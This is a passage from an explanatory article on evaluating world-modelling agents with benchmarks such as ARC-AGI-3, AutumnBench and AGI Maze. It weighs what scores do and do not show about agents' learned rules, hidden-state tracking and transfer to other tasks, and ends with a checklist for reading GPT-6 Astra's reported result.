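More testing doesn't necessarily raise the score. Aioanei and colleagues trained the model on 736 replies that included checks. Among its replies that defined a rule, the share that checked the rule against the record then rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels it completed on 30 games held out from training fell from 141 to 55. The checks may not have caused the drop, because the trained model also wrote replies more than three times as long under the same time limit. Still, the score can't be used to measure how carefully an agent tests its rules.

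A low score also needs careful interpretation, because one failure is weak evidence of what a model can do. The researchers restored the game and the conversation at four points in failed plays and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without help.

### Testing the learned rules directly

Pan and colleagues tested an agent's rules outside the path it had played. The agent uses Claude Opus 5 to explore a game and write the game's rules as short Python programs. The rules must agree with every recorded step before the agent may continue, and it later merges and simplifies them.

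The researchers then froze the rules for three games and checked them against random play on screens the agent had never seen. They also altered two of the games:

| Game | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lp85 and ft09 | Accept valid steps on new screens | All accepted |
| lp85 with new layouts | Predict the next arrangement of tiles | 4,160 of 4,160 correct |
| ft09 with a new click rule | Reject steps that break the old rule | 4,031 of 4,031 rejected |
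| ls20 | Accept valid steps on new screens | 99.47% to 99.95% accepted |
| ls20, before simplification | The same | 67% to 70% accepted |

The layout and click tests resemble AutumnBench's prediction and change-detection tasks, and the final rules scored perfectly on them. This is good evidence that an agent can win ARC-AGI-3 games with a world model that is also accurate outside the path it took to win. However, the tests cover only three games, and the new click rule was easy to notice because each click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38.

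In the last row, rules that had to match every recorded step still rejected about a third of valid steps on new screens. An agent that stopped revising its rules at that point could have won the game and scored well, even though its rules were often wrong on other screens.

Pan and colleagues also asked an environment-level query, whether a level can be won within its budget. They altered two levels of the game sc25 to make the budget slightly too small. In all six runs, their agent proved that its rules allowed no win, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Such a proof shows that the actual level can't be won only if the agent's rules are accurate. In two runs, the agent overestimated the budget needed to win, and it corrected its rules only after learning that a smaller budget was enough.

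GPT-6 Astra, which scores 100% on the public games in the Provider Adapter, did worse here. Even with coding tools, it didn't find the correct minimum cost of winning in any of its six runs. On one level it answered 22 when the minimum was 19. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in one of six runs. These failures show that a model can win such games almost perfectly and still be unreliable about what is possible in them. They don't prove that the models had the wrong rules, since finding the lowest-cost win is hard even for someone who knows every rule.

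### How well the tests cover hidden state

The two AutumnBench worlds whose hidden state changes by itself supply only six of the 129 problems, so an agent that failed all six could still score 95.3%. Both worlds are also deterministic, so an agent can track a hidden timer by counting steps and never has to weigh several possible hidden states that change at random.

*Memento 3* (2026) points out that the last level of ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game, hides everything outside the player's surroundings. This level is an exception to the criticism in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* that tests like ARC-AGI-3 are effectively fully observable, but it is worth only a quarter of one game, or one point on the whole public set.

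AGI Maze tests more directly whether an agent can track hidden state, by giving it the rules and hiding the map. The agent knows its starting cell and the size of the maze, and gets a short message after each move. It has to find a key, a treasure and the exit. Rivers carry the agent in a direction it isn't told, and pits move it to other pits.

In 5×4 mazes with both rivers and pits, random walking succeeded 3.2% of the time within 200 steps, and none of four small language models did better. Over a few trials, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When they wrote notes before each move, their rates rose to 60% and 70%. Since the models already had the rules, this suggests that much of the difficulty was keeping track of the maze. Newer models would probably do better, but we can't tell how much better from a high ARC-AGI-3 score.

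### From grids to other tasks

To see whether AutumnBench measures something useful elsewhere, Warrier and colleagues compared its ranking of models with four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 6 | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 0.70 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 3 | 0.50 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 0.26 |

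They read the first result as consistent with world-modelling ability carrying over to software work. A simpler explanation is that more capable models do better at most tasks. The weak correlation with mathematics is slight evidence against that, but all six models scored between 73% and 94% in mathematics, so those scores distinguish the models less clearly.

Small changes in scores could also change some of these correlations a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on AutumnBench by half a point. If that order had been reversed, the correlation with TerminalBench would be 1.00 instead of 0.50. Change detection alone has a correlation of only 0.26 with SWE-bench. Six models are too few to establish whether AutumnBench scores track performance on software tasks. It would be more convincing if training that raised a model's AutumnBench score also raised its score on software tasks by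 more than a similar amount of other training did.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra's result amounts to human-level general intelligence, and it points out that the benchmark's environments have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. In ordinary work, the same action may succeed one day and fail the next, other people change things, and there is often no reset.

### Testing prediction without exploration

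Two designs from 2026 isolate the modelling part of the problem. *AutoWorldModel-Bench* tests whether coding agents can do research on world models. The agent gets a simple predictive model and a fixed amount of computation to improve it on eight games. The games supply the true state of every object, so the model doesn't have to interpret pictures.

Codex-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the starting model in 63 of 64 sessions. In 91% of sessions, the winning change was substantial, such as a new training objective or architecture, rather than an adjusted setting. Because agents beat the starting model nearly every time, the size of the improvement would be more informative than whether they improved it at all.

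The other design trains small predictive models from scratch on recorded random moves. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) sets three prediction tasks: the player's position after one move, the player's position after several moves without seeing the steps between, and the message that follows each move. The test mazes differ from the training mazes, and an answer counts only if it matches exactly.

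Testing on new mazes catches a simple form of overfitting. For four-move sequences in 3×3 mazes, one model with extra memory got every training example right but scored 97.5% on new mazes. A model whose memory had the same two-dimensional layout as the maze scored 100% on new mazes. Counting a sequence as correct only if every prediction in it is right also exposes small errors. A standard transformer predicted 98.1% of single messages correctly but got all eight in a row right only 86.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the model with the two-dimensional memory.

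| | AutoWorldModel-Bench | AGI Maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester evaluates | A coding agent's research | A small model's predictions |
| What the designer supplies | Object states and a starting model | Recorded moves and, in most tasks, the map |
| What it leaves out | Working out a world by acting in it | Choosing what to try |

Potapov's test mazes have new layouts but familiar rules, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 agent meets new rules. Potapov used the test mazes to choose between models, so the best scores may be slightly too high. Both designs make it easier to tell poor modelling from poor exploration.

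### Reading one reported score

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, shows what to check:

1. Which problems did the model play? It played the 55 semi-private games, so replaying public games can't explain the score.
2. Could the answers have leaked? Earlier OpenAI models had played these games through OpenAI's interface. The best of them had scored 7.78%, so they had seen few of the later levels. The risk is small.
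3. What was the setup? This was the Provider Adapter. The best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.
4. Is this the best of several runs? Yes, but it makes little difference, because the six reasoning settings averaged 98.3%.
5. What does 100% mean? It means matching the median person among those who finished each level. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that person, on average.
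6. Could practice on similar games explain it? The score can't rule this out. Results in a different format would help.
7. Does it show a world model? Astra's notes contain rules it could use to predict, which is good evidence. But the score includes no questions about parts of a game that Astra didn't need, and its answers about sc25 were poor.
8. Where does the result apply? It applies to deterministic games with a fixed goal and no time pressure.

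A fair summary is that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory system, won nearly all of 55 unfamiliar games and usually took fewer actions on a level than the median person who finished it.
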